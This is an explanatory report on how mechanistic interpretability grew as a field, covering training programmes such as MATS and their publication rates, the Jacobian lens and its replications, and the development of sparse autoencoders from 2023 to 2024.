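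Computer science as a whole also drew many more newcomers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) tracks people publishing for the first time in the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of entrants with no earlier publications on record rose about 21-fold, and the number who had previously published in another field rose about 20-fold. The influx of students and physicists into interpretability may therefore partly reflect the wider growth of computer science.

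The same study compared about 159,000 first-time authors who had an established computer scientist as a co-author with about 15,000 whose teams were all newcomers. Those with an established co-author were more likely to keep publishing, on all three of the study's measures. This could be because experienced colleagues help, or because they choose promising people to work with. If they do help, a field with perhaps 50 full-time positions in early 2024 could absorb only a limited number of beginners.

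### What lowered the cost of entry

After Nanda left Anthropic, he found the public software so frustrating that he wrote TransformerLens. He modelled it on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool that Nelson Elhage and Olah had built, so outsiders got something close to what the company's staff already used. Nanda wrote it for models resembling GPT-2. Other people now maintain it, and his *TransformerLens* page lists support for more than 9,000 open models.

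Large models remained hard to study because they don't fit on an ordinary computer. Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric addressed this by running large open models on shared machines and letting researchers read and change their activations remotely. It started in 2024 with $9 million of public money from the US National Science Foundation, so safety charities weren't the only funders of the field's growth.

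Nanda also published learning guides and lists of open problems, which let beginners start a project without having to invent one. In the 2025 version of his guide, he advised readers who already knew some Python and machine learning to spend no more than a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they should try research in sprints of a week or two and continue only the ones that went well. On this timetable, a reader would begin serious research after about two months. Nanda thought the subject unusually easy to learn alone because it needs only modest computing power and most experiments produce results quickly.

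One of Nanda's exercises shows how little a first experiment requires. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2, and averages the activations for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding it to the small model's activations should make its answers more cheerful. The student then has another language model rate how cheerful the answers are and checks whether the score goes up. By 2025 he also recommended language models as tutors, arguing that they could supply knowledge of the subject that a beginner lacked.

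For programming practice he sent readers to ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. Students build a small transformer and learn to read its activations, patch them, and use a sparse autoencoder. Weekend hackathons require even less commitment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026) invited individuals or teams to join a chat server on a Friday in June and submit a project by Sunday. Participants voted on the entries, and there was no prize.

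Sparse autoencoders also became easier to use once companies and non-profits released trained ones, because newcomers no longer had to train their own on larger models. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite EleutherAI's release of autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model. Google DeepMind did the same for its Gemma models with Gemma Scope. Neuronpedia, a website run by the non-profit Decode Research, lets visitors look up individual latents and the texts that activate them without writing code. In his 2025 guide, Nanda told beginners that they needed to know how to use a sparse autoencoder but not how to train one.

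Some of the newcomers went on to build tools for later arrivals. Anthropic credits two of its fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with an open-source library for tracing circuits, which they wrote with guidance from two staff researchers. The library's circuit diagrams for Gemma rely on components trained for Gemma Scope. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia, so students can now trace circuits in a browser.

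Most of these aids came too late to have started the influx. Gemma Scope and Bau's service date from 2024, and the circuit-tracing library from 2025. People who entered in 2023 had open models, TransformerLens, Nanda's writing and early versions of the courses. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, also made many people curious about language models around the same time. No one can say how many would have come without the tools. But a few people wrote the main library and guides within about a year, which is little work compared with training researchers one at a time.

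### How many senior researchers changed subject

Among the leaders of the three university groups, only Tegmark changed subject close to 2022, and he came from physics. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, co-authored *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with 28 others. Nir Shavit of MIT, who made his name in parallel computing, presented a poster at the 2025 New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop. Tegmark, Murfet and Shavit all built their reputations outside machine learning. These records contain no clear case of a senior machine learning researcher leaving another topic for mechanistic interpretability after 2022.

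Little has been written down about what the newcomers did before they entered the field. Companies don't publish their employees' career histories, and academic author lists give an affiliation at most. The programme of the New England workshop, NEMI (2025), lists 75 posters, with a title and usually one presenter's name for each, but not the presenters' career stage or previous work. Someone could look up every name, both there and at the much larger ICML workshop, but nobody has published the results.

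The workshop's 75 paper titles show that participants were studying a wide range of models, including models of proteins, music, images and translation. Only six of the titles mention sparse autoencoders.

The evidence for juniors is better but also uneven. Student theses, fellowships and group pages are public, whereas an experienced engineer who changes teams inside a company leaves almost no public record, so juniors look more dominant than they were. A mass move by well-known machine learning professors would still have been hard to miss, since their papers and students would have followed them. On the available record, the field grew mainly by training beginners and absorbing language researchers who were already close to it.

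## Training programme records: how long newcomers took to publish

If the field grew mainly by training beginners, how fast it grew depended on how long the training took. The best records come from MATS, a fellowship through which many outsiders entered the field. Fellows spend about three months on a research project under a mentor, and many then stay for an extension. Most MATS records cover every branch of AI safety, but the fellows Neel Nanda mentors, known as his "stream", work only on mechanistic interpretability.

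### Nanda's stream

Nanda chooses people mainly by watching them do research. For the round that began in September 2025, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. They could study for as long as they liked beforehand, so the limit doesn't show how long a beginner needs to get started. About 32 applicants then joined a paid five-week online phase, which consisted of three part-time weeks of study and small projects and a two-week full-time sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects went on to twelve paid weeks in Berkeley, where each pair worked on a paper. Nanda kept the online phase for summer 2026, and MATS (2025) again advertised about 32 places.

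The online phase started on 29 September 2025 and the Berkeley phase ended on 27 March 2026, so the course took just under six months, including a two-month gap. Many fellows then take an extension of three to twelve months to finish the paper and sometimes write a second. Peer review adds more months. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that training a model on a narrow subject leaves marks in its activations that simple tools can read. The team, which included Nanda and a MATS researcher, posted it in October 2025, and it appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. A beginner who enters the stream should probably expect a conference paper after about a year, although a first draft can come much sooner. In the summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten people who had not got past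 the online phase write papers based on their two-week sprints.

By his own count, Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years by August 2025 and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, along with 15 papers at top conferences. Seven of his former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier AI companies, and two were leading teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Joseph Bloom, who has a double degree in computational biology and statistics and worked under Nanda in winter 2023–24, heads model transparency at the institute, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*.

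Nanda published these figures in a call for applicants, so he had a reason to present them well. The call is also slightly inconsistent, saying in one place that all recent scholars had published a paper at a top conference as joint first author, and in a footnote that almost all had. Fifteen papers with two first authors each would cover at most 30 of the 50 people. The footnote adds that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review, which may explain some of the gap. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel* lists 46 publications, several at ICLR 2026, so the volume is believable, but the list doesn't mark which ones came from MATS.

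The call also lists the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts, more detail than most sources give about newcomers. Thirteen came from academic machine learning: nine doctoral students or recent graduates, three master's students and a postdoc. The rest included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, three independent researchers and two quantitative traders. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels had each written several good interpretability papers before they joined, but in summer 2025 five of the eight scholars had minimal experience of the subject. Halfway through that programme, Nanda was already using their achievements to advertise the next round.

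Mentoring took surprisingly little of his time. He met each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over twelve weeks. Four pairs took about 72 hours, plus time for online messages and selection. He described his main contribution as lending scholars his research taste, such as by choosing a good problem, spotting a dead end or designing a test that could settle a question. He thought these skills take a long time to learn but little time to use. If he is right, a newcomer can write a good paper quickly because someone else supplies the judgement, and a first paper doesn't show that its author could have run the project alone.

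### Papers by fellows across MATS

A May 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process gives figures for a much larger group. One of its pages, MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, matches fellows against a tracker of their papers. It counts each person once, under the latest phase they attended, and separately lists people who stayed for an extension.

| Programme | No extension: fellows with a paper | Extension: fellows with a paper | Both groups |
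|---|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 | 65% |
| 6, summer 2024 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 | 76% |
| 7, winter 2025 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 | 77% |
| 8, summer 2025 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 | 59% |
| 9, winter 2026 | 12 of 87 | none listed | 14% |

Programme 9's figure would be low even if its fellows were as good as any before them. They started in about January 2026, so they had roughly four months to do the research, write it up and get it online, while the summer 2024 fellows had nearly two years. If the cohorts are otherwise alike, about one fellow in seven has a paper after four months, three in five after just under a year, and three in four after a year and a half. The winter 2023–24 cohort doesn't fit this pattern, because it had the most time and still reached only 65%. Either that cohort was weaker or the tracker missed some of its papers.

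Extension fellows look better for several reasons. They have more months of paid research, and MATS expects them to use the time to turn their projects into publications. MATS also selects them. In winter 2023–24 it considered mentors' endorsements, the grades on fellows' research plans and whether fellows had found outside funding, and it accepted 72% of applicants. More recently it has accepted about 80%, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. People with a promising result are also more likely to want to stay. Those who stay are not counted in the table's first column, so fellows without an extension look worse than the programme as a whole. The combined column avoids this problem.

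The table includes only 51 of the 63 fellows from winter 2023–24, and 75 of the roughly 90 that MATS gives for summer 2024. Some of the missing fellows probably returned for a later programme, and the table counts them there. If none of the missing fellows had published, the shares would fall to 52% and 63%.

The source is also a reason for caution. Its overview, MATS (2026), has no named author, and the whole site appears to be machine-generated. Its written conclusions sometimes contradict its tables. For example, the conclusion on one page is that alumni mostly credited MATS with giving them connections and a stronger CV, but research and technical skill rank first in the table. Another page gives the number of published fellows in programme 9 as both 12 and 13. The numbers are probably accurate enough for rough shares, but not for small differences between cohorts.

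MATS's announcements give totals instead of rates. MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations, when it invited applications for summer 2026, and over 630 researchers, more than 215 papers and over 17,000 citations by August 2026. Both counts work out to about one paper for every three fellows. This is consistent with the table, where most fellows have a paper, because several fellows often write one together. The announcements also report that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, though MATS says elsewhere that this figure covers people who finished before 2025.

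These totals don't separate interpretability from other subjects. Interpretability featured in about half of the final presentations in winter 2023–24 and made up a smaller share of later programmes, so the rates are only a rough guide to how interpretability fellows did. Nanda claims that almost all of his recent scholars had a paper at a top conference, which would put his stream well above the MATS average. This is plausible, since he had seen each of them do research twice before the main phase began.

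### What alumni and mentors reported

Alumni surveys include work that a tracker of papers may miss. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, the forum where much AI safety work first appears, so the standard for counting as published was lower than in Nanda's count of conference papers.

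People who have published may be more willing to answer a survey about their careers. The 72 replies imply about 157 alumni in all, and 49 of those who replied (68%) had published. The true share could be anywhere from 31%, if nobody who ignored the survey had published, to 85%, if all of them had. It is probably somewhere in the middle, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, reached people from newer programmes. MATS reports the answers by cohort, and the shares below combine fellows with and without an extension.

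| Programme | Replies | Any publication | Top conference paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 23 | 74% | 43% |
| Winter 2025 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

Twelve of the 33 summer 2025 fellows already reported a publication, although they answered during their programme or soon after it. The share with a top conference paper keeps rising with time, while the share with any publication levels off at about three-quarters. This suggests that most fellows who publish at all do so fairly quickly, then need another year or more to get through peer review. However, the groups are small and, according to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to reply.

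Mentors were more optimistic than the later records justify. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, they assessed 56 scholars and judged that 77% could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a safety research organisation. More than two years later, the tracker had found a paper of any kind for 65% of that programme's fellows. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because the mentors were rating what people could do, and some scholars may have chosen jobs in which they didn't publish. Even so, such ratings are weak evidence of how many people will publish. When the programme ended, more than 60% of the scholars still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field.

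Counting papers also measures only part of what a training programme is for. In late 2025 one MATS mentor wrote that most of the projects at a recent poster session looked fairly shallow to him. He thought fellows had an incentive to choose work with visible results, because that helps their careers more than three months of thinking would. A short programme can still produce influential research. MATS lists among its fellows' work *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, one of the 2023 papers that made sparse autoencoders popular.

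### Selection and the missing comparison group

MATS fellows might have published just as quickly without MATS, because the programme has become very selective and its fellows are far from typical beginners. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 15% in winter 2023–24 and 4.3% in summer 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage). For summer 2026 it made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants (between 5% and 6%).

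Interpretability streams were at least as competitive as the other streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* counts 604 people who applied to eight interpretability streams for summer 2026, excluding Nanda's. Mentors put only 41 of them on their ranked lists. A high score for mathematics raised an applicant's chance of being listed more than a high score for programming or research skills did.

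Many fellows were already heading into the field. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked them what they would most likely have done without the programme. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor, and another 13% said they would have done such research with a mentor. Only 21% said they would have been working on something unrelated at a technology company. In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but this figure includes people who were unsure, and people who enjoyed a free fellowship may overrate its effects.

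Applications also partly predict who will publish. For four programmes, the 2026 analysis fitted statistical models to what fellows had submitted before they arrived. The models scored a fellow who later published above one who didn't about three-quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. For the two most recent programmes, the most useful predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. The analysis tested each model on the same fellows used to fit it, which inflates the models' measured accuracy, but some of the fellows' output was still clearly predictable before their MATS training began.

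Applications were much worse at predicting how mentors would rate fellows. They explained 8% of the variation in ratings in winter 2025, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. Selection may still have been useful, because once a programme has turned away 95% of its applicants, those who remain are so alike on paper that it is hard to tell them apart from their applications. But the results do suggest that luck decides many cases near the cut-off.

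MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, and mentors had ranked their applicants. The last people admitted and the first people turned away should be similar in ability, so comparing their papers two years later would give a reasonable estimate of how much the fellowship helps people publish. Nobody has published such a comparison. In late 2025 a MATS representative suggested a long-term study of several training programmes, including SPAR, a part-time remote programme that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round. SPAR selects less strictly than MATS, so the study would have to adjust for applicants' ability to separate the effects of training from those of selection.

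Tougher selection should also have produced better fellows over time, but people disagree about whether it did. The same representative wrote that technical ability had consistently improved, citing mentors' ratings among other measures. In the 2026 analysis, however, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would hide real progress. A critic in the same discussion thought the typical fellow had become worse, because about half could no longer explain why AI might threaten human survival. The representative disputed this but agreed that mentors now cared more about skill in running experiments than about knowledge of safety strategy.

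At first, the number of mentors limited how many beginners MATS could take. MATS's *Summer 2023* reports 60 fellows and 15 mentors. In the following programme, 95% of the mentors who answered a survey said that taking one more fellow would take time from their own projects. The supply of willing mentors then grew quickly. For winter 2025, 87 people offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS took around 40 mentors and 80 fellows. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of the mentors who applied. By then the limits seem to have been money, staff and the number of mentors MATS trusted to choose good problems. In 2026, MATS moved from two programmes a year to three to expand.

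Early newcomers also progressed faster because the field was young. In The Inside View's 2023 interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda recalled being surprised that someone could become one of the world's top researchers in the subject within a year, because so few people worked on it. He estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people by then. Someone who joined in 2022 had only a few important papers to read and many easy questions left to answer. Later arrivals had better tools and teaching but more to catch up on, so a publication rate from one year may not hold for another.

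### The Jacobian lens, July to October 2026

A recent case shows how fast people who already have some training can build on a new method. On 6 July 2026, Anthropic announced a technique called the Jacobian lens in *A global workspace in language models*. The lens translates a language model's activations into words, including words for concepts the model is using but has not written down.

A language model ends with a step that turns its last activation into a score for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word it could produce next. An older technique, the logit lens, applies that step directly to an activation from an earlier layer. This often fails because the layers in between change how the model represents things. The Jacobian lens corrects for the change with a table of numbers, J, which records how much a tiny change in each number of the earlier activation would alter each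 number near the end of the network, averaged over many texts. For an activation h, the lens calculates

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is the model's own rescaling step and W is the table that it normally uses to score tokens. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) reports a replication by Nanda and two of his MATS scholars, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, on an open model with 27 billion parameters. They used 25 short texts to calculate J, while Anthropic had used 1,000. Anthropic had given Nanda a draft of its paper in advance and asked him to review it. In the commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, two other reviewers mention exchanges with Anthropic from the end of May, so Nanda's group may have had several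 weeks' head start.

The main claims held up, but some experiments did not. The lens found the right hidden concept when the model read a misspelled word or a question in another language. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda said might be because his team had made mistakes or because the model was weaker. On questions that required two facts in sequence, changing the final answer inside the model worked better than changing the intermediate fact, so that test was poor evidence of step-by-step reasoning. He suspected the questions were too easy.

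Nanda wrote that a coding agent given only the paper reproduced the method pretty well, though he recommended checking its results. Other people didn't need to reimplement the method, because Anthropic had released its code and *Jacobian Lens* offered ready-made lenses for several models. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, describes a quick replication attempt on GPT-2 that used few samples and failed. The failure may reflect GPT-2's limitations more than the lens's, because GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the models in the other tests.

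An improved version appeared by mid-August. *R-lens* addresses a problem with the original lens, which gives mostly meaningless tokens in a model's early layers. J is calculated backwards from the end of the network, and errors build up at each layer. The R-lens reduces these errors, with almost no extra computation, by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the factor by which the model rescales its activations. When a model read "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the original first found it at layer 14. In tests on ordinary models and on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, the R-lens did better than the original on all but the smallest model of each kind, and its advantage grew with model size. Removing the directions it found also harmed the models'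 answers more than removing the original's in nearly every case, which is some evidence that the models were using them.

The R-lens came from researchers outside Anthropic who already had ties to the field. The files in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* are on Blank's account, which links the work to Nanda's stream and to people who had seen the paper before it came out. The six weeks between the announcement and the R-lens therefore reflect how quickly selected, supervised researchers can work with open code and AI assistance, excluding the months it took to find and train them.

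In October, about three months after the first lens came out, Anthropic described a further version, the J++ lens, from a project led by Kola Ayonrinde in its fellows programme. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy numbers to the average, so Ayonrinde's method sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate J for each one and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, this mostly discards the bad clusters. The method also adopts the R-lens's change to the backward pass. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens found the concepts behind a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting.

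## The papers: what newcomers added

We can't tell from publication rates whether newcomers produced anything that the founding teams would not have produced anyway. The history of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is useful evidence, because so much of the field's growth was in SAE research. Newcomers wrote one of the two papers that established the method in 2023. Large companies then scaled it up, while students and independent researchers did much of the work on its flaws and on linking it to circuits.

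### The first results on language models

The first step came from people already in the field. Conjecture's December 2022 report, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, had good results on artificial data but weak ones on a real language model. Lee Sharkey, one of its three authors, later said the weak results were probably due to training the SAEs too briefly and to his dividing the sparsity penalty by the number of latents, which made good settings harder to find. Sharkey recalled that a newcomer named Logan Smith spotted the second mistake.

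Smith was then working with Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Robert Huben on a follow-up that Sharkey supervised. They published it as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) in September 2023, nine months after the interim report. Their affiliations were EleutherAI, MATS and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, while Sharkey had moved to Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The paper lists no university department or large AI company, and Smith and Huben had grants from funders of AI safety work.

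They studied Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, small open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Their SAEs read the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer updates and passes on. This list has 512 numbers in the smaller model, and the SAEs in the main comparison had twice as many latents (1,024). A training run took less than an hour on one graphics card.

To test whether the latents were interpretable, the team used a scoring method that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. GPT-4 writes an explanation of a latent based on five pieces of text that strongly activate it. GPT-3.5 then uses only that explanation to predict how active the latent will be on each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. One latent, which GPT-4 explained as the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55.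 Another, explained as actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, which means the explanation failed to predict the latent's activity.

On average, the latents scored higher than single positions in the residual stream, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis and independent component analysis (ICA). The advantage was clear in the early layers, but ICA scored about as well by layer 4, and in the last layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might partly explain this, since late latents are often easier to understand from what they cause the model to write than from what it has read.

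A second experiment tested whether the model used the latents. The model had to complete sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The team also ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied some of the latents' values from that run into the original run. Copying a few latents moved the model's prediction further towards its prediction for the "Vanessa" version than copying the same number of PCA directions did.

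The SAEs also lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Its predictions were now roughly as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) followed in October and examined a much simpler model in far more detail. The model had one layer with 512 neurons. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on it, using 8 billion activations, while Cunningham's team had used at most 50 million.

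Anthropic mostly analyzed an SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No neuron did anything similar. The closest one responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

For a broader test, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each on how confidently and specifically he could explain it, and on how well the explanation fitted examples from across its range of activation. The team regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't guess what a typical neuron represented. This is limited evidence, because a single team member rated only 162 latents and neurons, but the gap is very large, and latents also scored higher when Anthropic's Claude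 did the scoring automatically.

The paper also ruled out one of the two basic solutions to superposition that Anthropic had proposed in 2022, building models without it. Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron in such a model could still respond to more than one feature, and gave a small example of why. Suppose that four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds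 to two features.

The two teams knew of each other's work. Trenton Bricken commented on the interim report before it came out and later replicated it. The Anthropic paper credits both Sharkey's team and Cunningham's, and it came out so soon after the newcomers' paper that SAEs would evidently have become known without the newcomers. Sharkey estimated that even his earlier report had brought progress forward by only 0.1 to 4 months.

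Anthropic's paper studied only a one-layer model, so the newcomers' paper still added results on deeper ones. Bricken and colleagues cited those results as a reason to think that their own findings would carry over. Cunningham's team also published its code and used models that anyone could download, so a student could repeat the work in an afternoon. A conference version, with Huben as first author, appeared at ICLR in 2024.

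### Scaling up in 2024

It was still unclear whether SAEs would work on the models people actually used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported results on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on its middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations.

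Many latents represented fairly abstract concepts. One was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. When the researchers set it to a high value while the model read correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted what the code would have printed without the bug. Setting a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal value made the model describe itself as the bridge.

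Most of these latents did not closely match any single neuron. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, *Scaling Monosemanticity* found that 82% of latents had no neuron in any earlier layer with a correlation above 0.3.

The team also found latents related to security flaws, deception and biological weapons. They warned against reading too much into this, because a model can have a latent for lying without lying.

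*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), published by OpenAI in June, describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens. One of the team's main concerns was dead latents, which stop activating during training and waste the compute spent on them. In Anthropic's largest SAE, 65% of latents were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. In OpenAI's own tests, up to 90% died without countermeasures. The team initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. With these changes, only 7% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead.

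Gao and colleagues also showed how much an SAE's apparent quality depends on the measure. A common measure compares the SAE's reconstruction with setting the whole residual stream activation to zero, which damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. By that measure, their largest SAE preserved 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. They preferred to estimate the compute needed to train a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 did when it ran on the reconstruction, which was 10% of the compute needed to train GPT-4.

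Newcomers could not have done this scaling on their own, because neither company lets outsiders read its models' activations, but some took part as employees. Cunningham and Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA tutorials, co-wrote Anthropic's scaling paper, which came out eight months after Cunningham's own paper.

### Shrinkage, splitting and absorption

Many later papers tried to solve basic problems that the scaling papers had left. The first is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty lowers a latent's value, as it lowered red from 1 to 0.95 in the colour example. For a single latent with true value a and penalty multiplier λ, the loss is lowest at a − λ/2. The reduction is the same for strong and weak features, so weak ones lose a larger share of their value, and any below λ/2 disappear.

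Statisticians had known about this side effect since the 1990s. Gao and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing it out in SAEs.

Another problem is that the list of latents depends on how many the researcher asks for. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. Their SAE with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 latents there were three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 there were many more. Splitting can be informative, since nobody on the team had thought to look for that third kind. But it also means that no single SAE gives the definitive list of features that Anthropic had hoped for in 2022.

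Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "begins with L" and "lion" as two directions of length one at right angles. If an SAE has one latent for each direction, both are active at strength 1 on the word "lion", and the penalty is 2λ. If the lion latent instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation perfectly on its own at strength 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The L latent then stays off for "lion" but still activates on most other words beginning with L. It would seem like a good detector of those words to someone looking at the texts that activate it.

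Absorption matters for safety because someone who uses a latent to watch for deception needs it to be active every time deception occurs, and it might be inactive only because a more specific latent has taken over. *A is for Absorption* (2024), by David Chanin and colleagues, measured the effect with first-letter features in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs. They first checked how well one latent could identify each letter and whether adding a second helped. The second latent helped a lot for L, which indicated splitting, but made little difference for N. They then counted the cases in which the letter's own latents were inactive and a more specific one had absorbed the information. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at a time. Most of the team were taking part in LASR Labs, a London training programme for safety research.

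Their result was awkward for the field because researchers had mostly been competing to make SAEs larger and sparser at the same level of error. Gao and colleagues had noted in a footnote that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct activations perfectly with one active latent at a time, without explaining anything.

### Four redesigns

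Most attempts to fix shrinkage changed the rule that decides which latents stay on. Suppose an encoder gives four latents the values 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on one token, and 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 on another. The rules treat these values as follows.

| Rule | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original SAE) | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 |
| TopK, two per token | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.4, 0, 0 |
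| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, two per token on average | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

OpenAI's scaling paper uses TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so nothing pushes the surviving values down. OpenAI's team tested this by fixing which latents were on and then searching for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These tended to be higher than the original SAE's values, but not higher than TopK's. TopK latents were also easier to describe. Automatic explanations written as short token patterns caught over 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations as they did for the original design, with slightly more false alarms. TopK's weakness is that it keeps the same number of latents on every token. In the table, it drops a strong third latent on the first token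 and keeps a very weak second one on the other.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had proposed a different solution in April 2024. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used one part of the encoder to select which latents were active and another to set their strength, and applied the penalty only to the first. Its SAEs needed half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction.

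Three months later, the same team simplified the idea in *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) by giving each latent its own threshold. Their rule, JumpReLU, sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The loss counts how many latents are on, regardless of how large their values are, which removes the cause of shrinkage. The thresholds are hard to train because moving one very slightly almost never changes which latents are on for a given activation, so the usual training method gets no signal about which way to move it. The loss does change smoothly when averaged over many activations, and the team estimated its slope from values that fell close to the threshold.

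On Gemma 2 9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and often slightly better. Some latents were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and such latents tend to be hard to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of the total. Five human raters found the latents from the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues described their design as a "mild improvement", which seems fair. DeepMind then used JumpReLU for the SAEs it released in *Gemma Scope* (2024).

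Outsiders contributed the next two designs. Bussmann, an independent researcher, Leask, a computer scientist at Durham University, and Nanda, the head of DeepMind's interpretability team, worked together through MATS on *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Their change to TopK was small. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and an average of 32 latents per token, BatchTopK keeps the 4,096 × 32 largest values in the whole batch. Some tokens then used a single latent and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch, which makes the SAE a kind of JumpReLU.

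Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models they tried, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On the Gemma model, it also always had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest setting, with 16 latents per token. The researchers assumed that people could interpret the latents because the design was so close to TopK, but they didn't test this. A practical advantage of BatchTopK over JumpReLU is that the user chooses the average number of active latents directly, without training several SAEs to find the penalty that produces it.

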